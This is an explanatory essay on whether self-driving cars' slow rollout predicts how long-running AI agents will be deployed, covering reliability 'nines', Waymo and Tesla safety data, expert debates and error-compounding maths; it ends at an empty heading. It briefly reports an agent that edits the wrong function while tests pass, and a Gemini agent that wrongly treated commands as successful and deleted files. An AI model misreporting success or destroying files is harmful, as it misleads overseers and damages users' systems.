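# Whether the slow path of self-driving cars predicts how long-running AI agents will be deployed

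## The two things compared: driverless cars and software agents that work alone

A self-driving car is a car driven by software. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (software that reads and writes text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to do work on a computer. Self-driving cars performed convincingly in demonstrations many years before anyone could pay to ride in one with an empty driver's seat. Some people expect a similar delay before companies let agents do important work unsupervised. Others think the wait will be much shorter because software work differs from driving.

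### An agent at work

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps without a human approving each step. It works in a loop. The language model writes a command, such as one to open a file. An ordinary program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which uses it to write the next command. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the agent runs out of time or budget.

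Suppose an online shop has a bug that sometimes applies a discount code twice. A programmer describes the problem to an agent in two sentences and goes to lunch. The agent searches the shop's code for the word "discount" and opens the files that turn up. In one of them, the function that calculates the total subtracts a discount that another part of the code has already subtracted. The agent edits the function and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the rest of the shop still works. Two of them fail, so the agent reads the error messages, revises its edit and runs the tests again. This time they all pass, and the agent submits the change for merging into the shop's code. All that might take forty commands, but the programmer comes back to a single submission.

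To make the same repair with a chatbot, the programmer finds the suspicious file herself and pastes it into the chat window. She reads the suggested fix. If it looks wrong she says so, and if it looks right she copies it into the file, runs the tests, and pastes any errors back into the chat. This is per-step review, in which a human checks each output or action before it takes effect. Chatbot users do this more or less without noticing, just by reading the answers.

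The difference shows when something goes wrong early. Say the shop's code contains two functions with nearly the same name, and the checkout page uses only one of them. An agent that opens the wrong one at its fourth command can go on to edit it, write a new test for it and get a full set of passes, all of it beside the point. The chatbot's user had a decent chance of catching that slip on the spot, because she knows which function the checkout page calls. The agent's user meets it an hour later, if at all, inside a tidy submission with green ticks next to it. (There are arrangements in between. Many agent products stop and ask before certain commands, and a careful user reads the whole submission before merging it.)

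Current agents can fix bugs of this sort. The dispute is over reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds on work it is able to do and how bad its failures are. An agent that fixes the discount bug in nine attempts out of ten can do the job, but the tenth attempt matters more to someone deciding whether to stop checking its work. In that attempt, the agent may leave the bug in place, which wastes an afternoon, or it may wipe the table of customer orders.

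Engineers often measure reliability by the number of nines in the success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Over a thousand tasks, those rates leave 100, 10 and 1 failures. Each added nine removes nine out of every ten remaining failures, even though the step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI group until 2022, argues that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. A count of nines also needs a unit, which people who compare cars with agents tend to leave out. A 99.9% success rate means something quite different when measured per task, per command or per mile.

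### From demonstrations to paid rides

In July 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals. A person still had to steer for some fifty of the 2,850 miles, though a layman might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The next demonstrations used vehicles with nobody aboard. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and no vehicle got as far as eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's was the fastest. Two years later DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and respond to one another, and six finished. Google hired several of the leading engineers from these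 contests for the self-driving project it started in 2009, which later became a separate company, Waymo.

On 20 October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. It was the first ride on public roads with no driver in the car. Waymo began testing with an empty driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017. It started charging for rides there in December 2018, with an employee at the wheel to take over, and opened the service to the general public without one in October 2020. Service followed in San Francisco in 2022, in Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited basis, in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

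The industry had promised far more, but Nissan, General Motors and Tesla all missed their target dates. Nissan said in 2013 that it would sell self-driving cars by 2020, General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019, and Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

| Stage | Date | Years since the previous row |
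|---|---|---|
| A computer steers a minivan most of the way across the US, with two people aboard | July 1995 | – |
| Five vehicles with nobody aboard finish a closed desert course | October 2005 | 10 |
| First ride on public roads with no driver in the car | October 2015 | 10 |
| The public can pay for a ride with an empty driver's seat, in Phoenix | October 2020 | 5 |
| Waymo gives 250,000 rides a week | April 2025 | 4½ |
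| Waymo runs about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities | October 2026 | 1½ |

The delay was twenty-five years counting from the minivan, fifteen from the desert race and five from Mahan's ride. The desert race seems to me the fairest starting point for a comparison with agents, because it was the first long test with no human aboard to rescue the machine. However, its closed course had no pedestrians and was very different from a city.

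Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, shows how quickly a deployment can be reversed. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver there struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about twenty feet.

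On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into the company, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Pulling over is sensible after nearly any collision, so years of ordinary driving can fail to reveal a rare case like this one, where it was not. But much of the harm to Cruise came from its dealings with its regulator, which a better driving program would not have fixed.

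### The expansion since 2020

Waymo kept operating and grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. It was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In late October the company was operating in 15 US cities. California alone accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

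Waymo does not disclose the exact size of its fleet (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). The best recent figures come from people familiar with its plans who spoke to the news site Semafor. They put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, with targets of 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The industry has a poor record of meeting such targets.

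Mileage has grown in the same way. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Three months earlier the total was a little over 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), so the cars drove about 50 million miles in one quarter, roughly as many as in the four years from 2021 to 2024. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total was above 300 million, according to 新浪汽车's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026).

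Driverless cars were delayed for years and then expanded quickly, and both sides of the argument about agents cite this history. People who expect agents to be deployed slowly point to the fifteen years between the desert race and the first paid driverless rides, while those who expect fast deployment point to the twenty-five-fold growth in weekly rides between 2023 and 2025. The second group adds that once the hard part was done in Phoenix, it did not take another fifteen years in Los Angeles.

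Waymo's technical limits and high costs complicate the optimistic reading. Its cars are Level 4, which means they do all the driving, but only under certain conditions and in chosen areas. IIHS notes that Level 5, a car that can drive itself under all conditions, does not yet exist. The Alphabet division that houses Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong, although that division also contains other ventures.

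Part of the delay, though, may have come from the AI methods of the time. Early self-driving systems used a separate module for each job, such as spotting pedestrians, tracking cars or reading traffic lights. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes that approach as unmaintainable at scale. The company has since moved to fewer, larger models, which benefit from more data and computing power much as language models do. Agents already start with such models. If the old methods account for much of the fifteen years, agents should avoid that part of the delay, but we cannot tell from the dates how large that part is.

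Rare events account for some of the slow progress of driverless cars. Thirumalai writes that Waymo's cars now encounter one-in-a-million events every week. At about four million miles a week, something that happens once in a million miles would happen about four times. A test fleet driving ten thousand miles a week would take about two years to encounter it once, which is one reason developers rely heavily on simulated driving.

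### How the cars compare with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in the same places. The figures through June 2026, per million miles, are these:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
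| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Both figures include all such crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

The same table shows roughly how many nines driving requires. An average human driver drives about 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, which is more than five nines, and Waymo's cars achieve slightly more than six. The 1995 minivan had not reached two, though its failures were miles in which a person had to steer, while the other figures count miles in which somebody got hurt. The comparison is therefore loose, but it gives a fair sense of the gap between a good demonstration and a service.

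The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo's analysts count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be around 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

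Other limits of the comparison matter more. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few freeway miles. None of the five metropolitan areas in the data gets much snow. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo began opening its service to riders in Denver, which does get much snow, in September. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive ones. The company also says it has driven too few miles to report a separate result on deaths. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

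Empty cars explain less of the 82% drop in Waymo's injury crashes than they might seem to. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Crashes that set off airbags also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not the seats are occupied.

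In an outside check, IIHS researchers led by Eric Teoh got mostly similar results. They used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, covering 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and non-events, they had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. From the descriptions, they judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of these to the police. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 crashes amount to a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

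The IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because both depend on the same federal reports and on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

The IIHS results also vary by city. The cars' crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% above. Waymo's own table shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. The two sources cover different years, and the IIHS city figures include crashes that damaged only property, so the cars probably avoid harmful collisions in San Francisco much better than they avoid minor ones.

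In many of the crashes driverless cars still have, other people run into them. According to the abstract of the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, driverless cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers, but were rear-ended at a rate only 40% lower.

No comparable figure exists for Cruise. The IIHS team found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a driver would have reported to the police, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. Waymo, too, has remote staff who advise its cars on request, so its crash rates describe the cars together with that help.

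### Tesla's later start

Tesla instead began with driver-assistance software, which it sold for years while owners remained responsible for watching the road. It planned to improve the software until no one had to watch. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. A year later, Tesla expanded the part of the service that ran without one, according to iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026). In August 2026, Bonk called the progress slow and was still tentative in the headline of *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

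The service has since spread. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where it runs with no safety monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Some reports count eight, including 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026), which adds California.

Waymo thinks it is a mistake to try to develop driver assistance into full self-driving. In August it called this idea a "false summit", a ridge that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, took this as aimed at Tesla, which Waymo did not name. Waymo is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but the dispute is relevant to agents, many of which are also developing from products that a person supervised at every step. IIHS notes that supervised driving has its own risks,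 because watching a machine that rarely errs is monotonous, attention drifts, and many drivers trust the system too much.

Tesla has still driven too few miles without supervision to show whether its approach has worked. The company announced on 3 September that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). At the crash rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have about four injury crashes over a million miles, and a four-in-five chance of no serious ones. Tesla was adding a little over 100,000 unsupervised miles a week that summer, compared with Waymo's four million.

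## Stating the comparison as claims that can be checked

People drew lessons from self-driving cars for the rest of AI before software agents were a common product. Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, asked why AI had advanced so quickly in language and images while Google's self-driving project still had no large-scale service after thirteen years. Vance's main answer was that researchers grade models on average performance, whereas a car has to match people's worst-case performance. The best programs for reading handwritten digits get about 99.9% right, and the standard test can hardly measure anything better. A driver who made a hundred decisions a mile, and a fatal mistake in one of every thousand, would have a fatal crash after about ten miles.

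Vance estimated how reliable human drivers are from the American traffic death rate, about one per 100 million miles. At a hundred decisions a mile, that is one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. A very good language model of the time, from Redwood Research, was 99.997% reliable, so it failed about 300,000 times as often. Vance expected AI to close the gap eventually, but thought each added nine would typically take another unit of engineering effort.

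The figure of ten nines depends heavily on the choice of unit. Waymo's comparison, which counts miles and injuries instead of decisions and deaths, puts human drivers at a little over five nines. Readers who commented on Vance's post raised the more serious objection that drivers make far more than a hundred decisions a mile and correct most of the bad ones with the next one, as when they drift towards the kerb and steer back. The low death rate is also partly due to the design of roads and cars. It therefore describes a driver, a car and a road that compensate for one another's faults, which makes it a harsh standard for a model giving a single answer. An agent that runs the tests and revises its edit also catches some of its own mistakes.

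In October 2025, Karpathy made a similar case from experience in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. (Karpathy uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.) Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project took him on a faultless ride through Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. He now describes the progress since then as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes as much work as the last. He estimated that his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

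Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, and he puts production code, which real customers depend on, in that group. A mistake in it can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He exempts "vibe coding", in which someone lets an AI write a program and does not worry much about the result.

He also forecast that agents would take about a decade to work properly. He called this an intuition, averaged over some fifteen years of watching predictions in the field. By an agent he meant something close to an employee or an intern, and he said the agents of 2025 could not, for example, remember what someone had taught them or operate a computer well. Simon Willison (2025), in a note also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, replied that coding agents which run tools in a loop had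 already arrived. The decade is therefore a forecast of when agents could replace an employee or an intern, and a long-horizon agent can be useful well before that.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for agents, though less strange if Karpathy meant AGI. Mowshowitz also quotes a later clarification in which Karpathy said his timelines were five to ten times as long as those at a San Francisco AI house party. That implies the partygoers expect AGI in one or two years, so Karpathy was pessimistic only compared with an unusually optimistic group.

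### Whether driving counts as solved

Karpathy disputed that self-driving had taken a decade, because he considered it unfinished. By finished, he meant working at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence. In 2025 Waymo had few cars, was not making money on them, and employed remote staff to help them. Karpathy said the human had been moved out of sight, though he admitted he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system.

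Other sceptics extend this argument with evidence from Waymo and Tesla. Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025, seven years after it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, so a shortage of vehicles cannot explain its small fleet. Tesla had more driving data than anyone and still needed people to supervise its cars. The sceptics argue that if present methods could not handle rare events on the road after all that money and data, nobody should expect them to handle rare events in office work any time soon.

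Parts of that case are now out of date. Waymo's fleet had roughly doubled by October 2026, and Tesla now runs cars without a safety monitor in at least seven cities. No car can yet drive itself everywhere, but a company can use an agent to match invoices to payments even if the agent can't also negotiate the lease. Such an agent would resemble Waymo in Phoenix, which has been a working passenger service since 2020.

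### The replies

People often blame the slow progress of self-driving cars on the harm a crash can do. In the interview, Patel asked Karpathy how far that explanation applies to code. By Patel's figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or once in seven years. (An ordinary American drives about 13,500 miles a year, so covering that distance would take about thirty years, not seven.) A company that had to guarantee seven years without a mistake would find a coding agent much harder to release. Karpathy answered that it would be very easy to break some important system once in seven years.

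Patel then strengthened Karpathy's point by noting that an agent writes constantly, so it produces seven years' worth of human output much faster than a person does. Someone who drives an hour a day spends about 2,500 hours at the wheel in seven years. A company with a thousand agents running day and night would reach that total in under three hours. If its agents had one serious failure every 2,500 hours, the company would have about nine a day.

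Patel next objected that the early self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply. If a man in the road waves the traffic to one side, a modern model has some idea what he wants without special training. Bringing agents into a new line of work might then be like bringing today's robotaxis to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy agreed that the new models generalise better, but said they remain fallible, with many gaps that someone still has to fill. Waymo's quick expansion after Phoenix supports Patel, but Waymo was doing the same job in each new city, while an agent that moves from code to tax returns has to do a different one.

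Patel also pointed out that a car must react at once, using a model small enough to run on board, while an agent can take its time on a large model in a data centre. Each new robotaxi also requires building a car, while copying an agent costs very little. Karpathy accepted most of this and said that anything purely digital is vastly easier than anything physical. He added that law, insurance and public opinion would still be obstacles, and wondered what the agent equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be. Slower, larger models may well make fewer mistakes. Cheap copying speeds up the spread of agents that already work, but it also multiplies the errors of an agent prone to mistakes such as deleting the wrong table.

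### Useful without many nines

Some writers doubt that agents need to be nearly as reliable as a driver. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Management as AI superpower*, bases the decision to delegate on three quantities: the hours a task takes by hand (*H*), the chance that the AI's output is good enough (*p*), and the hours spent instructing the AI and checking its work (*c*). Someone who tries the AI first and redoes the failures by hand saves *pH* − *c* hours on average.

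Mollick's example comes from GDPval, an OpenAI study that compared AI with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking the AI's version took about one. Judges rated GPT-5.2, a leading model when Mollick wrote, as good as or better than the human 72% of the time. Mollick puts the saving at three hours a task, which allows about an hour for writing instructions and waiting. With two hours spent on instructions, waiting and checking, using the AI would save time on average at any success rate above 29%, well below one nine (90%).

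This counts only time and assumes that the checker spots every bad result. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate and how hard to check, and redoes a task only after noticing an error. Suppose the worker alone gets 95% of tasks right, the AI gets 72% right, and the worker catches half of the AI's errors. If the worker delegates everything, the share of good results is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 85%. The worker saves many hours, but the employer gets nearly three times as many bad results as when the worker does every task alone. A worker who weighs success against effort can rationally choose this, so time saved is a poor guide to whether the checking was good enough.

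Marc Brooker (2026), in *It’s time to be right*, expects defects to limit the market for agents more than lack of ability will. Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, sorts defects by how often they happen and how serious they are:

- Almost nobody will use an agent whose defects are both frequent and serious.
- Frequent but trivial defects still leave a large market, in things like email summaries and throwaway scripts.
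- If defects are rare but serious, the users are mostly experts who can review and repair the work.
- Everyone can use an agent whose defects are rare and trivial.

A comment in *AI demands unprecedented reliability* gives search engines as an older example of the frequent and trivial kind, saying that people have made them useful even though they are extremely unreliable.

On this view, agents can spread widely while failing often, as long as somebody checks their work or the failures do little harm. This counters the claim that agents will be useless for a decade. It is a weaker argument against the claim that companies will have to keep checking agents' work for a decade, because Mollick's calculation includes an hour of an expert's attention for every task.

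### Organisations as the brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They cite self-driving cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers. Two of the three had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads in high-stakes fields decades after its invention, largely for safety reasons.

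They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

If they are right about organisations, the delay in deploying self-driving cars is weaker evidence about nines of reliability than Karpathy thinks. Regulators, insurers and a wary public caused some of the delay, and better software would have shortened that part only a little. Their being right would also mean that agents could become reliable enough for a job several years before anybody lets them do it unchecked.

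### Five claims, scored for three technologies

The comparison with driving bundles together five separate claims. The table gives a verdict on each for chatbots, driverless cars and long-horizon agents.

| Claim | Chatbots | Driverless cars | Long-horizon agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures must be very rare before supervision can go | No: users read each answer, so supervision never had to go | Yes: one failure can kill, and a passenger has no time to step in | Depends on the task: a bad draft wastes an hour, a bad payment loses money |
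| Each nine costs equal effort | Hardly matters: people used chatbots widely when they had few nines | Perhaps: the evidence is mainly engineers' experience | Unsettled: a good automatic check can make nines much cheaper |
| Failures cannot be undone | No: the user can ignore a bad answer | Yes for a crash, no for a drift across the lane | Partly: a team can restore an edited file but cannot unsend an email |
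| Rare situations cannot be rehearsed | Mostly no: developers can try millions of prompts before release | Partly: simulators cover many rare events, but surprises remain | Partly: developers can copy a company's code, but not its customers |
| Humans cannot check cheaply | No for short answers on familiar subjects | Yes: a supervisor must watch constantly and react in seconds | Depends on the work: tests check code quickly, but a long report takes an expert's time |

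Almost none of this applies to chatbots, which helps explain why they reached so many people so soon after their first convincing demonstrations. Most of it applies to cars. Some of it applies to agents, and how much often depends on which actions a company lets them take.

The claims also depend on one another. Failures have to be very rare only if nobody can undo them or catch them in time, so the number of nines of reliability a job needs depends on how easily people can check the work and reverse mistakes. How long it takes to reach that reliability depends on how much work each added nine requires and whether rare situations can be rehearsed. An agent that drafts replies for a clerk to approve may need only one or two nines (90 or 99 percent), in which case the work needed to reach a fifth hardly matters.

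The claim that failures must be rare before companies remove human review would be weakened if companies stopped reviewing some consequential kind of agent work while agents still got, say, one task in a hundred wrong, and kept to that decision after the first bad incident. A few months without review would prove little, since Cruise removed the supervisors from its cars and then lost its permits.

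**What would count against equal effort.** Testing this claim requires a record of failure rates on a fixed kind of work, and of the engineers' time and computing power spent on reducing them. The claim would be wrong if the third nine took clearly less effort than the second, which would favour a short delay, or clearly more, which would make Karpathy's forecast too hopeful. His evidence is thin, since he was unsure how many nines his team had gained. Equal effort also doesn't mean equal time, because a company that doubles its engineers or computing power may get the next nine sooner.

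In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive how many model calls an agent needs to reach a given reliability if it asks the model the same question several times at each stage of a task, with no feedback on which answers are right. For a task of *n* stages and an acceptable chance of failure δ, the number of calls grows in proportion to *n* log(*n*/δ). Each tenfold cut in δ therefore adds the same number of calls, as in the march of nines.

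For a task of a hundred stages, raising reliability from 90% to 99% increases the total by only about a third, and going on to 99.9% increases the new total by about a quarter. A perfect check at every stage removes the logarithm and nearly all of the increase. But asking the model again doesn't fix a mistake it makes every time, and much of the engineering in the march of nines probably went into fixing such mistakes.

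The best evidence against the claim that agents' failures are irreversible would be incident records in which teams repaired every error easily, including those they noticed late. Errors caught within a minute are a weak test. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026) argues that software can be worse than driving in this respect. A poor decision on the road usually doesn't affect the next trip unless it causes an accident, whereas programmers build on a poor design until undoing it takes more work than starting again. Agents can also do more damage than chatbots, because they can act on a false belief where a chatbot would only give bad advice. Jack Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini, working as an agent, wrongly treated its commands as successful and went on to delete a series of files.

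Developers could test whether rehearsal misses serious failures by listing every one they find in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions should not reach real systems. After release, they could compare that list with what goes wrong in use. If almost every serious failure was already on the list, rehearsal works for that kind of job. Driving gives some reason for caution. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that developers did not anticipate phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. It also notes that a language model's answer can change when someone reorders the words of a prompt, so a rehearsed task may go differently after a small change in its wording.

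Researchers could test the claim that agent work takes a long time to check by planting serious errors in finished work and seeing how many the reviewers find. If reviewers found nearly all of them in a small fraction of the time the work takes by hand, that would count against the claim for that kind of work. The reviewers should first have seen several weeks of good output, because that is when attention slips. Google learned this with self-driving cars around 2014, when it lent them to employees for commuting and filmed the employees while the software drove. According to John Markoff's report, quoted in *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), the company then gave up on occasional human oversight and designed a slow car with no steering wheel or pedals.

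Someone reviewing an agent's work has more time than a driver and can choose what to check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) recommends checking selectively, because checking every small action takes too much effort. It also warns that users may stop checking altogether as agents improve, and describes keeping users in practice as a growing part of the purpose of checks. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between verifiable and open-ended work also matters here, because a program can check code against its tests thousands of times a day, while only another researcher can judge whether a paper was worth writing.

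### Stalled, late or only in some work

"It will be like self-driving cars" can mean three different forecasts. The first is that agents' failure rates will stop falling while they are still too high for unsupervised work. The second is that failure rates will keep falling and people will stop supervising agents, but only years after convincing demonstrations. The third is that agents will work unsupervised only where people can easily check results or undo mistakes.

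Self-driving cars have mostly been late, but they did not stall, and they kept improving in the years when people called them a failure. They also fit the third forecast, arrival in some work first, to a good degree, because the cars that now run without drivers do so in chosen cities. Karpathy also predicted lateness, and he described the problems as difficult but tractable. The sceptics who say that driving remains unsolved come much closer to predicting a stall, while Brooker's sorting of defects suggests arrival in some work first.

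Different evidence would support each forecast. In a stall, several generations of models would fail about equally often on the same work, despite heavy spending to improve them. If failure rates kept falling while companies went on reviewing everything, agents would be late, and either the remaining failures or the companies' own habits could be responsible. If new companies then dropped the reviews and did well with the same agents that older rivals still supervised closely, the older companies' habits were causing the delay.

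We will learn very little from single cases. A coding agent that works unsupervised in 2027 would not refute Karpathy, who was talking about something like a full employee. And if a lawyer in 2030 still reads every contract an agent drafts, that would not show that agents had stalled, since the lawyer probably does the same for junior colleagues.

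## Calculating how errors add up over a long task

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long tasks, because a long task offers so many chances to make one. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and a task has *n* steps, the chance of getting through it without a mistake is

success = (1 − ε)^*n*

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting a 100-step task right. At the same rate, it would get the forty-command repair of the discount bug right 67% of the time. This effect is called compounding error. The chance of success falls as the number of steps grows, because an unrepaired mistake at any step spoils the result.

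To finish a 100-step task 99% of the time, an agent must get each step right 99.99% of the time, which allows a mistake at only one step in 10,000. To finish a 1,000-step task equally often, it must get each step right 99.999% of the time.

All this assumes that nobody repairs anything. Suppose instead that the agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its mistakes before they do harm. Only the rest count, so

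success = (1 − ε(1 − *r*))^*n*

If the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, the rate of lasting mistakes drops from 1% to 0.1% per step. The 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the agent still makes one mistake per task on average. Repairing half of the mistakes would give a success rate of 61%, and repairing 99 in 100 would give 99%.

In this formula, catching nine errors in ten has exactly the same effect as cutting the error rate per step tenfold. It may also take much less work, since a programmer can write a decent set of tests in a few days. But tests catch only the errors they check for, and *r* is zero for an edit to the wrong function that passes them all.

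### The assumptions, and LeCun's argument

The formula without repair assumes that the error rate stays constant, mistakes are independent, nobody repairs them, and every step is necessary. The last assumption is often false for agents. An agent that opens three files to find the right one has taken two unnecessary steps, and a mistake while reading one of the wrong files may not affect the result.

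The number of failed runs depends on whether mistakes are independent. Suppose 100 runs of the 100-step task contain 100 mistakes in total. If the mistakes are scattered at random, they spoil about 63 runs, but if they come in clumps of five to a run, they spoil only 20. An agent whose mistakes are concentrated in some runs will therefore finish more tasks than its average error rate suggests.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known use of the formula as an argument against language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he argues that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If those chances are independent, the probability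 of a correct answer falls exponentially with its length. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption", but he held to the conclusion. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that autoregressive models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

A thousand-word answer has roughly 1,300 tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing a fatal error, only about two such answers in a million would be sound. Chatbots plainly do better than that, so either fatal errors are far rarer than one token in a hundred or the calculation's assumptions are wrong.

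*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tokens hardly matter. It cites measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context, while grammar and nearby words largely determined the rest. If only nine tokens in a hundred can spoil the answer, a 1% error rate per token gives 91% success over 100 tokens instead of 37%. This alone doesn't refute LeCun, because if the share stays at 9% as the text grows, success still falls exponentially, only eleven times more slowly. Success avoids exponential decline only if the important tokens become a smaller share of longer texts, which the paper proposes as a hypothesis but does not measure.

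A stronger reply is that some systems can recover from their errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling such a system, for instance one in which a program checks each step of a proof and rejects the bad ones. If the system goes off track at 1% of steps and then has a 50% chance of recovering at each step, it will be on track about 98% of the time, however long the output. Miranda proposes comparing this model with the exponential one on real systems, but reports no results. If even a small share of errors can't be repaired, the chance of being on track still declines exponentially, but more slowly.

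LeCun's algebra is therefore sound, but it applies only to long sequences in which every step matters and no step is checked. Even for those, it can't be used to predict the length at which failures become a problem, because that depends on an error rate that engineers keep lowering. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that this snowballing of errors shows only how a model can fail to carry out a plan, not whether it could have made a good one.

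### Half-lives

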